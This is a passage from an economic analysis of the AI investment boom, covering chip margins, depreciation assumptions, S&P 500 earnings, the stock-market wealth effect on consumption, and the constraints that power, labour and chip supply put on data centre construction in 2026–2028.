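Goldman and the consensus both assume that AI spending will keep supporting profits, but by less each year, with no sudden stop. Goldman warns that profits would suffer more if spending fell or chip margins returned to their historical average. The damage would be concentrated, because ten companies account for 59% of the earnings growth that analysts expect in 2028, and Nvidia alone accounts for 21%.

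The growth rates in the note allow a rough estimate of how a plateau would affect earnings in 2028. If companies whose profits grow 106% produce half of a 30% rise in index earnings, they must have made about 14% of index earnings in 2025, or $39 of roughly $273 per share. At the consensus growth rates, they would make about $123 in 2027 and $32 more in 2028. If their profits stayed flat in 2028, index earnings would be about $428 per share instead of the $460 Goldman forecasts, and would grow 3% rather than 11%.

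This estimate mixes consensus growth rates with a Goldman forecast that already allows for narrower chip margins, so it may exaggerate the loss. It also assumes that flat spending would leave suppliers' profits flat, but if buyers stopped competing for scarce chips, prices could fall and reduce those profits.

### Why chip prices matter more than volumes

A chip maker's profit depends on how many chips it sells and how much it earns on each. In the earlier example, Nvidia makes a gross profit of $37,500 on a $50,000 chip. If it sells 10% fewer chips, its gross profit falls by about 10%. But suppose competition cuts its gross margin from 75% to 50% while production costs stay the same. The price then has to fall to $25,000, and gross profit per chip drops to $12,500. Even if it sold the same number of chips, Nvidia would lose two thirds of its gross profit, as much as if customers had canceled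 two thirds of their orders at the original price.

Memory profits can swing even more. Suppose a memory chip costs $7 to make and a shortage raises its price from $10 to $30. Profit per chip rises from $3 to $23. If the price then halves to $15, profit falls by 65%, even though the chip still sells for 50% more than before the shortage.

The recent rise in memory revenue depends heavily on prices. Researchers at the Export-Import Bank of Korea expect the world memory market to quadruple in 2026 to $886.5 billion, according to 金融界's *高盛策略师警告，AI投资热对美股盈利推动明年将逐步减弱* (2026). Chip makers can't build enough factories in a year to quadruple output, so most of the increase must come from higher prices.

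The same article, which an AI system compiled, cites UBS estimates that memory-related spending will rise from $367 billion in 2026 to $923 billion in 2027, while total AI investment rises from nearly $1 trillion to about $1.4 trillion. If the memory figures cover only AI, the rest of AI investment would fall by around $150 billion, but they may well include memory for phones and computers. Still, if higher memory prices account for much of the increase, AI spending could set another record in 2027 while most suppliers see little growth.

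Lower chip prices help the buyers, but only gradually. If the price of the $50,000 chip falls to $40,000, Nvidia's profit on each chip drops by $10,000 immediately, while the buyer's depreciation drops by $2,000 a year for five years. Index earnings therefore fall first and recover later, even if every dollar Nvidia loses goes to another company in the index.

Prices could also fall without a plateau in spending. Lee and Greenbaum note that Nvidia's margins are far higher than its competitors', which gives large customers a reason to switch to custom chips. If customers spent the savings on more computing, total spending could stay about the same while profit moved from Nvidia to its customers and competitors.

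In its September note, Goldman estimated that S&P 500 earnings could be about 10% lower if AI investment cooled, chip supply increased or new technology pushed chip prices down. A 10% cut to the 2028 forecast would leave EPS at $414, about the same as the 2027 forecast, erasing roughly one year of earnings growth. Goldman's chip analysts expect supply to stay tight until late 2027, which is one reason the bank worries more about 2028.

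Goldman Sachs points out that corporate profit margins have risen during the AI boom, whereas they shrank during the technology boom of the 1990s. High margins may suggest that the boom is healthy, but where they result from a shortage, they also have further to fall when the shortage ends.

### The dispute over how long chips last

Depreciation depends on how long companies expect their chips to last, usually four to six years. Lee and Greenbaum calculated yearly depreciation on AI computing equipment bought from 2026 on, using several possible equipment lifespans.

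| Useful life | 2026 ($bn) | 2028 ($bn) | 2031 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 165 | 655 | 1,045 |
| 4 years | 124 | 491 | 986 |
| 5 years | 99 | 393 | 921 |
| 6 years | 82 | 327 | 850 |
| 7 years | 71 | 281 | 728 |
| *Spending that year* | *494* | *808* | *1,127* |

Cutting the life from six years to three doubles depreciation in 2028, which would lower the buyers' profits before tax by $328 billion. By 2031 the difference shrinks to $195 billion. If spending stays flat, yearly depreciation eventually equals yearly spending, whatever life companies choose. In the worked path, the gap between spending and depreciation peaks at $400 billion and closes in year 6 with a three-year life, compared with $800 billion and year 9 with a six-year life. A longer life therefore raises reported profits during the boom but makes them fall further afterwards.

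Many analysts believe that the usual depreciation schedule of four to six years overstates what older chips are worth, Lee and Greenbaum report. Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips every year, each much more capable than the last, so a chip that still works can cost too much to run compared with its successor.

The main evidence for longer lives is that customers still pay to rent old chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips are several generations old, but their rental prices suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. Owners can use them for simpler work, such as answering routine questions or producing synthetic training data.

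Lee and Greenbaum concede that the high rents may only reflect today's shortage of computing. That makes the rents weak evidence about what would happen in a plateau. If companies stopped increasing their spending because they had enough capacity, rents on older chips would probably fall at the same time. Owners might then have to shorten their depreciation schedules just as the boost from rising spending disappeared.

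If companies decided at the end of year 5 of the worked path that their machines last only three years, they would have to write off the remaining value of their purchases from years 2 and 3. This would total $640 billion, on top of that year's normal depreciation of $1,040 billion. Analysts often exclude one-off charges like this from the earnings they follow, even though the companies did spend the money.

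### Whether AI revenue can outrun depreciation

Defenders of the spending reply that data centres earn money, so depreciation matters only if revenue fails to keep up. The next table uses the worked path to show how much revenue data centres need. For each dollar companies spent on equipment in the past five years, they earn 10 or 25 cents a year from final customers, such as households, after running costs. Each figure adds this income to the gap between spending and depreciation.

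| Year | No AI revenue ($bn) | 10 cents per dollar ($bn) | 25 cents per dollar ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 720 | 960 | 1,320 |
| 4 | 640 | 1,020 | 1,590 |
| 5 | 360 | 880 | 1,660 |
| 6 | 160 | 780 | 1,710 |
| 7 | 40 | 720 | 1,740 |
| 8 | 0 | 700 | 1,750 |

Each dollar of equipment adds 20 cents a year to depreciation, so total profits keep rising during the plateau if that dollar brings in more than 20 cents a year in revenue, and fall if it brings in less. Even at 25 cents, profit growth drops from 20% in year 4 to 4% in year 5.

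The hyperscalers seem to have been close to the dividing line in 2025. Revenue at the three largest clouds grew by at least $60 billion that year. By the five-year rule, the equipment in use at all five hyperscalers grew by about $320 billion, so each dollar of added equipment came with roughly 19 cents of new revenue before running costs. That figure is probably too low, since it leaves out Oracle's cloud and whatever AI adds to Meta's advertising sales. Cloud revenue has also grown faster in recent quarters, according to Goldman's December note. But depreciation is growing faster too. In the estimate based on Vanguard's series, it rises by about $210 billion in 2028, compared with $64 billion in 2025.

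Revenue from other businesses adds less to total profits because it is a cost to the customer. According to *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?*, about two thirds of companies pay for AI by moving money from existing budgets, most often from software (18%) and labour (11%). Software companies lose the revenue that customers move out of software budgets. If the money comes from wages, the customer's costs stay the same and the cloud company gains, but the former employees have less to spend.

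Total profits rise more reliably if AI makes the customers more productive. Goldman's May forecast assumed that this would add 0.4 percentage points to S&P 500 earnings growth in 2026 and 1.5 points in 2027. During second-quarter earnings calls, only 11% of companies gave a figure for AI's effect on a particular task, such as coding or customer support, and only 2% gave one for its effect on earnings. Earnings growth did not differ significantly between companies that reported productivity gains and the rest.

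Shareholders also expect an investment to do more than cover its depreciation. To keep earning their past returns on capital, the companies doing the spending would need more than $1 trillion of profit a year, while analysts expected about $450 billion in 2026, according to a Goldman analysis reported by Edwards (2026) in *AI may generate only half the profit needed to justify the investment*. Analysts' consensus forecast is already for return on equity, or profit relative to shareholders' capital, to fall by an average of seven percentage points in a year at the seven largest technology companies, according to *The AI Capex Boom's Hidden Tax on S&P 500 Profitability*, AdvisorAnalyst's summary of another Goldman report.

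Forecasts of the hyperscalers' profits don't depend on a surge in AI revenue. 中金在线's *高盛：2028年盈利担忧正在压制估值* (2026) reported in December that Goldman sees signs the investment is starting to pay off, but that analysts expect the hyperscalers' earnings growth to barely accelerate. If AI revenue grows faster than depreciation, these companies could earn more than analysts expect and make up for some of the profit growth that chip makers lose.

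## Share prices and household spending

Share prices can fall while AI spending and profits are still rising, because prices depend on the profits investors expect in later years. Households that own the shares then have less wealth and may spend less. Some economists think rising share prices have supported US growth at least as much as AI investment has.

### Why prices can fall before spending does

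Investors value a dollar of profit next year at less than a dollar today, because they could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime. If a company pays out all its profits and those profits grow at a constant rate forever, its share price is:

price = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

Suppose a company will earn $10 a share next year, and investors require a 9% return and expect 5% growth. The price is $10 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05), or $250. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4%, the price falls to $200, even though next year's profit is still $10. The valuation multiple, which is the price divided by next year's profit, falls from 25 to 20.

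Profits at AI suppliers are growing much faster than this, but few people expect that pace to last. The next table shows a chip maker that earns $10 a share this year. Investors expect its profits to grow 20% a year for a while, then 4%.

| Years of 20% growth | Required return | Price | Multiple of this year's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | $404 | 40 |
| 2 | 9% | $275 | 28 |
| 5 | 10% | $333 | 33 |

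If investors decide that the boom will last two years instead of five, the price drops by 32% at once, even though their profit forecasts for this year and the next two haven't changed and they never expect profits to fall. A one-percentage-point rise in the required return, for example from higher interest rates, cuts the price by 17% with no change in the outlook for AI.

Only a change in expectations moves the price in this way. If investors already expect capital spending to level off in 2028, a plateau that year is no reason for them to sell.

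### Goldman's 2025 scenario

In September 2025, Goldman Sachs estimated how far the S&P 500's valuation multiple could fall (reported in Edwards, 2025, *When AI’s ‘inevitable slowdown’ comes it could tank S&P 500’s valuation multiple*). In what the bank called an extreme scenario, the hyperscalers would cut capital spending back to its 2022 level. Suppliers would lose revenue equal to 30% of the $1 trillion in sales growth that Goldman expected from S&P 500 companies in 2026. If investors also lowered their long-term growth forecasts to early-2023 levels, the index's multiple would fall by 15–20%.

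Goldman estimated a year later that a cooling of AI investment would reduce earnings by 10%. Including that loss, the index would fall by 24–28%.

In Vanguard's series, growth in capital spending rose from 73% in 2025 to a forecast 87% in 2026, although analysts at the time had expected it to slow sharply in late 2025 and 2026. The S&P 500 rose 12%, from 6,502 when Goldman published its scenario to 7,297 on 4 December 2026. Earnings per share grew faster, from roughly $273 in 2025 to about $352 in 2026, so the price-earnings ratio fell 13%, from about 24 to 21. This was close to the low end of Goldman's range, even though capital spending nearly doubled. Higher interest rates probably explain part of the drop.

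### The fall in AI shares in late 2026

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, set a record on 6 October 2026 and was about 18% lower by 20 November. The table gives closing figures for three days of heavy losses. The figures come from Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026), CBS News' *6 reasons stocks are falling, and what you should do about it* and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

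| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | News at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | −4.4% | −5.5% to 24,315 | Votes to limit data centres |
| 20 November | −3.7% | −5.3% to 22,618 | High interest rates, turmoil at Nvidia |
| 4 December | −1.5% to 7,297 | −2.4% to 24,187 | Weak OpenAI revenue, late Nvidia filing |

The midterm elections of 3 November changed forecasts of capital spending, because voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to restrict data centres. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that two days later the technology analyst Dan Ives said he expected growth in capital spending to peak in 2027, instead of 2028 or 2029. He still expected spending of more than $1 trillion that year, but thought companies would drop at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States. UBS analysts estimated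 that construction pauses could put around 30% of the capacity due in 2028 at risk.

The pattern of losses on 5 November fits this explanation. During the day Nvidia fell 9% and AMD 15%, and Amazon fell 2.5% and Alphabet 2%, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Suppliers lose revenue when data centre construction slows, while the hyperscalers at least save cash.

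Financing costs hit CoreWeave and Nebius hardest. Both companies rent out AI computing and rely heavily on borrowing, and their shares had lost at least half their value since 6 October. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record high. Croucher (2026) argues in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* that the sell-off was mainly a judgement on how companies pay for AI. The Nasdaq fell 10% in the week to 20 November, although Nvidia had just reported that its revenue had more than doubled in a year. Ten-year Treasury yields were near 5% and the Federal Reserve was still raising rates.

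High interest rates lower share prices directly by raising the return that investors require. They can also slow construction by making borrowing more expensive, and Seattle DJC's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks* (2026) reports that worry about this had moved AI shares for months. The effects of politics, financing and slower capital spending overlap, so nobody can say how much of the fall each one caused.

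Some of the news had little to do with interest rates or building permits. Nvidia's shares fell 23% in the week to 20 November, in a month when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal. The board reinstated him the following Monday. On 4 December technology shares in the S&P 500 dropped more than 3.8%, even though Treasury yields fell, which should have helped share prices. Reports that day put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year, unchanged over two months and nearly 20% below its internal target. Weak sales at such a large customer for rented computing raise doubts about future demand for data centres.

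Capital spending itself had not fallen. The four largest spenders had just reported a record quarter and planned to spend more in the next. Capital Economics expects the worst for share prices to come later. In *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026), it forecasts that the S&P 500 will end 2027 at 17% below its October peak, as AI investment slows that year and then falls in 2028.

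### How much households spend out of share wealth

American households held about $61 trillion of shares and mutual funds in mid-2026. The fifth with the highest incomes owned 87% of that, or $53 trillion, according to the accounting and consulting firm RSM. Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026) estimates that shares made up 31% of household net worth by the third quarter, compared with 26% in 2000.

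Economists usually state the wealth effect as the number of cents that yearly spending rises for each extra dollar of wealth. It is hard to measure because good economic news can raise both share prices and spending. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) gets around this by comparing local areas within the United States. When the national market rose, employment and pay increased more in areas where residents owned more shares. The increases came in businesses that serve local customers, such as restaurants, and not in those that sell to the whole country. If a strong national economy had been the cause, both kinds of business should have grown. The results imply that household spending rises by 3.2 cents a year for each extra dollar of share wealth.

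*Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending* (Beach, Gamber and Moran, 2025) finds that the effect of wealth on spending has weakened as rich households' share of wealth has grown. It estimates that each extra dollar of total wealth raised spending by about 3.4 cents in 2000 and 2.6 cents in 2019. For shares, by contrast, Oxford Economics estimates that the effect rose from under 2 cents in 2010 to 5 cents, according to Fortune (2025). The lowest estimate here is from France's statistics office, INSEE, whose *With the rise of generative artificial intelligence, digital investment is contributing more* (2026) puts the long-run effect at about 1 cent for financial wealth and 2 cents for housing.

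The response also takes time. In INSEE's model, households react a little at once, and then each quarter they close about 6% of the remaining gap between their spending and the level their income and wealth would support. At that pace, they close 22% of the gap in a year. The same model fitted to data up to 2011 gives 21% a quarter, or 61% in a year, so the speed is very uncertain.

As with capital spending, the effect of share prices on GDP growth depends on how much they change. Suppose the value of households' shares rises by 10%, or $6.1 trillion, and households spend 2.7 cents of each extra dollar. Consumption rises by $165 billion, about 0.5% of GDP. If share prices then stay flat for a year, households keep up the higher spending, but the wealth effect adds nothing more to growth once they have fully adjusted their spending.

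### Comparing the wealth effect with AI investment

In October 2025, Pantheon Macroeconomics (2025) estimated that the wealth effect from technology shares added around 0.3 percentage points to annualised growth in the first half of that year, about as much as AI capital spending net of imports.

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank in Washington, considers the wealth effect larger. *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, EPI's briefing notes, finds that investment in AI-related categories added about 0.35 percentage points more than usual to GDP growth in early 2025, before subtracting imports. Adding the wealth effect and rounding up "aggressively" brings the total close to one point. *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, EPI's later summary of the briefing, puts the total at "over a percentage point", which is more than the notes support.

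Other estimates vary widely. Some measure the effect on consumption, so the table converts them to GDP growth using consumption's share of GDP, about 70%. The Goldman figure comes from investingLive (2025). Bigot and Espic, who wrote *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (2026), work at the French central bank. Scotiabank is a Canadian bank.

| Estimate | Period | Type of wealth | Points of GDP growth |
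|---|---|---|---|
| INSEE | 2025 | Financial | 0.1 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 Q2 | Shares and housing | −0.1 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 Q3 | Shares and housing | 0.2 |
| Pantheon Macroeconomics | 2025 H1 | Technology shares | about 0.3 |
| Scotiabank | Late 2023 to 2025 Q3 | Shares | 0.6–0.7 a year |
| Bigot and Espic | 2025 | All household wealth | about 0.7 |

Most estimates of AI investment's contribution after subtracting imports lie between zero and 0.6 points, so the two channels are of similar size. But most of the wealth estimates include gains unrelated to AI, and Scotiabank's also includes easier financial conditions, such as cheaper borrowing. Goldman and Pantheon disagree about whether the wealth effect was positive or negative in spring 2025, probably because they assume different delays between changes in share prices and changes in spending.

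### What a large fall could do

The next table shows the estimated eventual loss of consumption if share prices fell 20% or 30% and stayed there, based on the mid-2026 holdings of $61 trillion and GDP of $31 trillion.

| Cents per dollar | Source of the rate | 20% fall (% of GDP) | 30% fall (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | INSEE | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | EPI | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2.7 | Bigot and Espic | 1.1 | 1.6 |
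| 3.2 | Chodorow-Reich and colleagues | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 5 | Oxford Economics, in Fortune | 2.0 | 3.0 |

GDP would at first fall by somewhat less than household spending, because households would also buy fewer imports, but the multiplier would then add to the loss.

Published estimates are mostly within this range. EPI, which starts from holdings of only $40 trillion, calculates that a return to more normal valuations would cut share wealth by a quarter, or $10 trillion, and consumption by $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. In August 2024 Goldman Sachs estimated that each 10% fall in the market takes 0.45 points off GDP growth, according to investingLive's *Goldman Sachs say a stock market plunge could reduce US GDP growth* (2024). By that rule, a fall of 20–30% would reduce growth by 0.9 to 1.35 points. Goldman thought that only a fall of more than 20% would cause a recession when the economy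 was growing at over 2%. Oxford Economics (2025) expected a smaller effect, estimating in March 2025 that a bear market, usually defined as a fall of at least 20%, would lower consumer spending by 0.3 points that year.

In *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, written for the Atlanta Fed, Mitra and Rapach (2026) project that falls in share prices of 25%, 35% and 50% would cause declines in consumption that are large by historical standards. They also find that consumption has become more sensitive to the market, while Beach and her co-authors find that households now spend fewer cents per dollar of share wealth. Both findings can be true because share wealth is 50% higher relative to GDP than in 2000, according to The Economist's *Rich and retail investors keep pouring cash into stocks*. If spending per dollar of share wealth has dropped by about a quarter since then, a given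 percentage fall in the market would still reduce consumption, relative to GDP, by about 15% more than in 2000.

The losses in early November 2026 were much smaller. Menzie Chinn calculated on Econbrowser that the $3 trillion households had lost would reduce consumption by about $80 billion, out of $22.5 trillion a year. In his post *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), he argues that this alone would not turn GDP growth negative, since consumption had grown 2.5% over the past year. He adds that disorderly markets could make people and companies more cautious, which is harder to estimate.

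A fall in share prices would probably coincide with a fall in AI investment. EPI points out that companies build data centres because they expect large profits from AI, and that shareholders pay high prices for the same reason. If those expectations collapsed, investment and consumption would weaken together. The Federal Reserve could respond by lowering interest rates or by raising them fewer times. After the weak jobs report of 4 December, traders cut the number of quarter-point rises they expected in 2027 from three to two.

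### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Most share wealth belongs to people who change their spending very little when it rises or falls. Beach and colleagues estimate that the top fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while everyone else spends 7.5 cents. If the market fell 10%, the top fifth would lose $5.3 trillion and cut spending by about $42 billion, while other households would lose $0.8 trillion and cut spending by $60 billion. The combined cut would be 1.7 cents per dollar lost, well below the average of 2.6 cents for all wealth. These rates may not apply exactly to shares, as RSM notes that no American study has estimated them by income group for shares alone.

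Experience in 2022 also suggests that spending responds weakly or slowly to share prices. The Economist points out that the value of Americans' share holdings fell by a quarter relative to GDP that year, yet consumption growth only slowed and soon recovered. But households then had pandemic savings to draw on, and they may have less protection now. After the dot-com crash of 2000, the economy did go into recession.

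Households may also have treated part of their gains as temporary. Suppose a couple's shares rise from $400,000 to $600,000 over two years, but they plan their spending as if the shares were worth $500,000. If the shares then fall to $500,000, the couple has no reason to cut back. Chinn recalls that analysts used to distinguish paper wealth from real wealth, such as housing, for a similar reason. By 20 November, the fall had erased the Nasdaq's gains for 2026 but not those of earlier years, so shareholders who had not yet raised their spending in response to the 2026 gains had little to reverse.

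## Limits set by electricity, construction labour and chip production

A data centre can't sell computing until it has a building, electricity and chips. The capacity that companies can open in a year is therefore the smallest of the amounts that these inputs allow:

new capacity = the smallest of (power, buildings, chips)

Suppose that in one year power companies can supply electricity for 20 gigawatts of new data centres, builders can finish 25 gigawatts and chip makers can supply enough chips for 15. Only 15 gigawatts will open. Making 10% more chips would raise that total by 10%, but another power plant would not change it.

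The slowest input limits how much companies can build each year, and therefore how much they spend. If chip makers can supply enough chips for 15 gigawatts of new data centres every year and prices stay the same, spending on new data centres is flat and adds nothing to GDP growth, even if customers want twice as much. Spending can add to growth only while the supply of the slowest input keeps rising.

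Analysts disagree about which input is the main bottleneck. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) calculates that forecast chip sales would fill 207 gigawatts of new American data centres between 2023 and 2033, but expects energy shortages to prevent developers from building 63 gigawatts of that. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* argues that hyperscalers would already be spending more if they could get enough advanced processors and memory. Both may be right, since SemiAnalysis describes the present and BloombergNEF looks ahead to 2033.

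### What $1.2 trillion can build

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, made up of $28 billion for computing equipment, $11 billion for the building and $2 billion for power infrastructure. These figures scale up his model of a 200-megawatt campus, which costs $8.2 billion and uses as much electricity as 170,000 average American households.

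At this price, the $1.2 trillion that Goldman Sachs strategists expect the hyperscalers to spend in 2027 would buy about 29 gigawatts, though some of the money will go on replacing old servers and on Amazon's warehouses. Goldman's forecast of 3 December implies a similar cost, about $38 billion per gigawatt in 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost at $60–80 billion, according to The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality*. If he is right, the same budget would buy only 15 to 20 gigawatts.

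If 58% of the 29 gigawatts were in the United States, the country would gain 17 gigawatts in a year, twice what it added in 2025. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) puts additions at 6.4 gigawatts in 2024 and 8.5 in 2025, counting data centres of all kinds. It lists 13.6 gigawatts for 2026 and 36.3 for 2027.

The 2027 figure of 36.3 gigawatts looks very high. Goldman calls it "scheduled" and says that only 50–60% of scheduled capacity will open on time, but its figures seem to include that discount already. Its adjusted forecast for 2026, 2.2 gigawatts in the first quarter and 11.5 in the rest of the year, nearly equals the scheduled total. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the 2027 capacity would cost about $1.5 trillion, more than the hyperscalers are likely to spend worldwide that year. Other companies also build data centres, and ordinary data centres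 cost less, but the gap is large.

Longer forecasts differ just as much. Van Nieuwerburgh expects American developers to complete 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. Together with work on later projects, this would require investment averaging 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. BloombergNEF expects the country's total capacity, including existing data centres, to reach only 194 gigawatts by 2035. Even that is 83% higher than its December 2025 forecast.

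### Electricity

A new grid connection now takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). BloombergNEF estimates that the American grid has never connected more than 10 gigawatts of new data centre demand in a year.

The queues are long partly because developers apply in several places and build only at the best site. Counts of planned projects therefore depend heavily on how strictly "planned" is defined.

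| Source | Planned capacity (GW) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy | 45 | Known large projects in the US, July 2026 |
| Wood Mackenzie | 241 | Disclosed US projects, end of 2025 |
| Texas grid operator | more than 410 | Requests from large users in Texas alone, April 2026 |

The first figure, from Fierce Network's *AI demand pushes US data center capacity toward a doubling by 2029* (2026), covers only the power for computing equipment, not cooling. Wood Mackenzie (2026) found that developers were actively working on only a third of its 241 gigawatts. In Texas, where peak electricity demand has never exceeded about 85 gigawatts, Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of the requests to be phantom data centres. Few of these will need a transformer or a chip, so a fall in the number of announced projects is weak evidence about spending.

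American power companies are adding capacity quickly, but most of it can't run around the clock. They added 53 gigawatts in 2025 and planned a record 86 gigawatts for 2026, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The 2026 plan includes 43.4 gigawatts of solar, 24 of batteries, 11.8 of wind and only 6.3 of gas.

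Batteries only store electricity. The new generating plants of 2026 would supply about 21 gigawatts on average if solar farms average a quarter of their rated output, wind farms a third and gas plants all of it. Goldman Sachs expects data centres alone to use 25 gigawatts more in 2027 than in 2026. Existing plants can run for more hours, and batteries can shift solar power to the evening. EIA (2026) reports that operators added 8.3 gigawatts of batteries in the first half of 2026 and plan another 26 gigawatts for 2027.

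Shortages will probably be regional. Goldman sees the greatest risk to reliability in the Mid-Atlantic, the Mid-Continent and the Northwest, and thinks these regions may have to turn away some data centres. Texas and Georgia have more power plants on the way. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Chicago, holds auctions in which power companies commit to have plants available. According to EconoTimes, its auction for 2028–29 secured 6.8 gigawatts less than the grid needs for reliability.

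Gas plants can run at any hour, so developers have rushed to propose them. American gas power in development has risen by 50% to 378 gigawatts, mainly because of data centres (Martos, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*). The government's forecast for new gas plants over the next few years has nearly tripled (Storrow, 2026, *Trump and AI spark a natural gas boom*).

Gas turbine makers can't keep up with orders. GE Vernova's backlog grew from 100 to 116 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026, and the company was already taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 gigawatts and lead times of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). The two backlogs total about 186 gigawatts for customers worldwide,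 roughly half the capacity developers have proposed in the United States alone.

Transformers and switchgear, which connect a data centre to its power supply, also have long waits. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold three to four years of output on their main lines. One small transformer part has a lead time of three to five years, and the transformer can't ship without it. New factories take two to three years. Hitachi Energy announced one in Virginia in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. Siemens plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50% by 2030.

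### Generating power on site

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection build their own power plants. If the grid never connects more than 10 gigawatts a year, meeting BloombergNEF's forecast would require 48 gigawatts of on-site gas generation by 2035. Companies have announced 124 gigawatts, but BloombergNEF could find target dates for only 56% of that.

On-site power can also face delays, as a campus planned for Oracle in New Mexico shows. The developers applied for permits for two gas plants, each with emissions just below the level that triggers stricter rules. State regulators found that one of the plants could emit up to twice its requested limit. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and proposed fuel cells, which pollute much less.

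The fuel cells still need gas from a new pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route. In June, Oracle told investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there until 2029.

Companies accept this trouble because idle chips are expensive. The computing equipment for one gigawatt costs $28 billion. If it lasts five years, a year spent waiting for electricity wastes $5.6 billion of its value, nearly three times the $2 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh allows for power infrastructure. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). Earlier delivery can easily be worth that increase to an AI company.

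### Construction labour

Once they have permits, builders usually need 18 to 24 months to finish a data centre. Shortages of labour and supplies are the most common causes of delay, according to Goldman. Executives quoted in Index.vn's *Billions cannot buy time* describe a severe shortage of electricians and pipefitters, and say labour costs have risen by up to 30% at remote sites.

The Council on Foreign Relations article *The AI Bubble Is Getting Closer to Popping* reports that more than 80% of contractors have job openings. A quarter of workers in the building trades come from abroad and one in seven is undocumented, so immigration raids and stricter borders have made hiring harder. The shortage exists even though housing starts are down nearly 10% and commercial construction has fallen 13%. Many of the workers house builders let go are carpenters or roofers, who can't simply take over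 an electrician's job.

As a rough estimate, if a fifth of the $13 billion that a gigawatt costs in buildings and power equipment pays for workers on the site, and each worker costs $200,000 a year including overheads, a gigawatt takes 13,000 worker-years. Doubling American construction from 8.5 to 17 gigawatts a year would then require about 110,000 more workers. Keeping it at 17 would require no further hiring except to replace people who leave, so the labour shortage limits growth in construction much more than it limits construction at a steady rate.

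Higher wages are a minor cost by comparison. On the same assumptions, a 30% rise in labour costs adds about $0.8 billion, or 2%, to the cost of a $41 billion campus. Data centre developers can therefore outbid house builders for electricians, and when they do, total construction may not grow.

Companies can also save labour by assembling parts of a data centre in factories. Nebius, which rents out AI computing, used this method at its New Jersey site, where the developer planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling took much longer than putting up the walls. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the job took 10 or 11 months, which they still consider very fast.

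Inexperienced developers are likely to cause more delays. Companies that have never built a data centre announced 52 of the 100 largest American projects, BloombergNEF found. Hyperscalers take 5.3 years from the start of planning to opening, and other developers take 8.4. Nearly all the difference arises before construction begins, while developers are securing land, permits and power.

In spring 2026, news outlets reported that half of the data centres due that year faced delay or cancellation. The claim came from Sightline Climate, a research firm that found only 5 of the 12 gigawatts expected in 2026 under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that two hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 gigawatts, and that their own forecast of hyperscaler capacity for the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. They sell data to investors and suppliers, so they have an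 interest in showing that rival counts are wrong, but they argue convincingly that most of the cancelled projects had no equipment on order and would never have opened in 2026.

Goldman is less optimistic. In the past, only 72% of the capacity scheduled to open within four quarters did so on time. But most late projects still get built, so delays usually move spending from one year to the next. If $100 billion of work slips from 2027 to 2028, growth is lower in 2027 and higher in 2028.

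### Local opposition

By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had introduced bills to pause data centre construction, and at least four counties in Indiana had imposed pauses. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed these measures in June because they affected places where hardly anyone planned to build, such as Maine, which had less than 5 megawatts of projects. They also observed that opposition rarely stops a large, funded project, though it can add months of hearings.

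Voters' support for the ballot measures of November 2026 weakened that argument because it led analysts to expect less construction. UBS considered 30% of 2028 capacity at risk. If developers had planned to add 17 gigawatts in a year and lost that share, they would build 5 fewer gigawatts and spend about $210 billion less.

Companies facing local opposition could still spend much of that money by sending the chips to another state or country, or by putting them in existing buildings. If the projects moved abroad, American builders would lose up to $66 billion of work on buildings and power infrastructure. That work has the least import content of any part of AI spending, so local opposition could reduce US GDP more than it reduces worldwide AI investment.

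### Chips, packaging and memory

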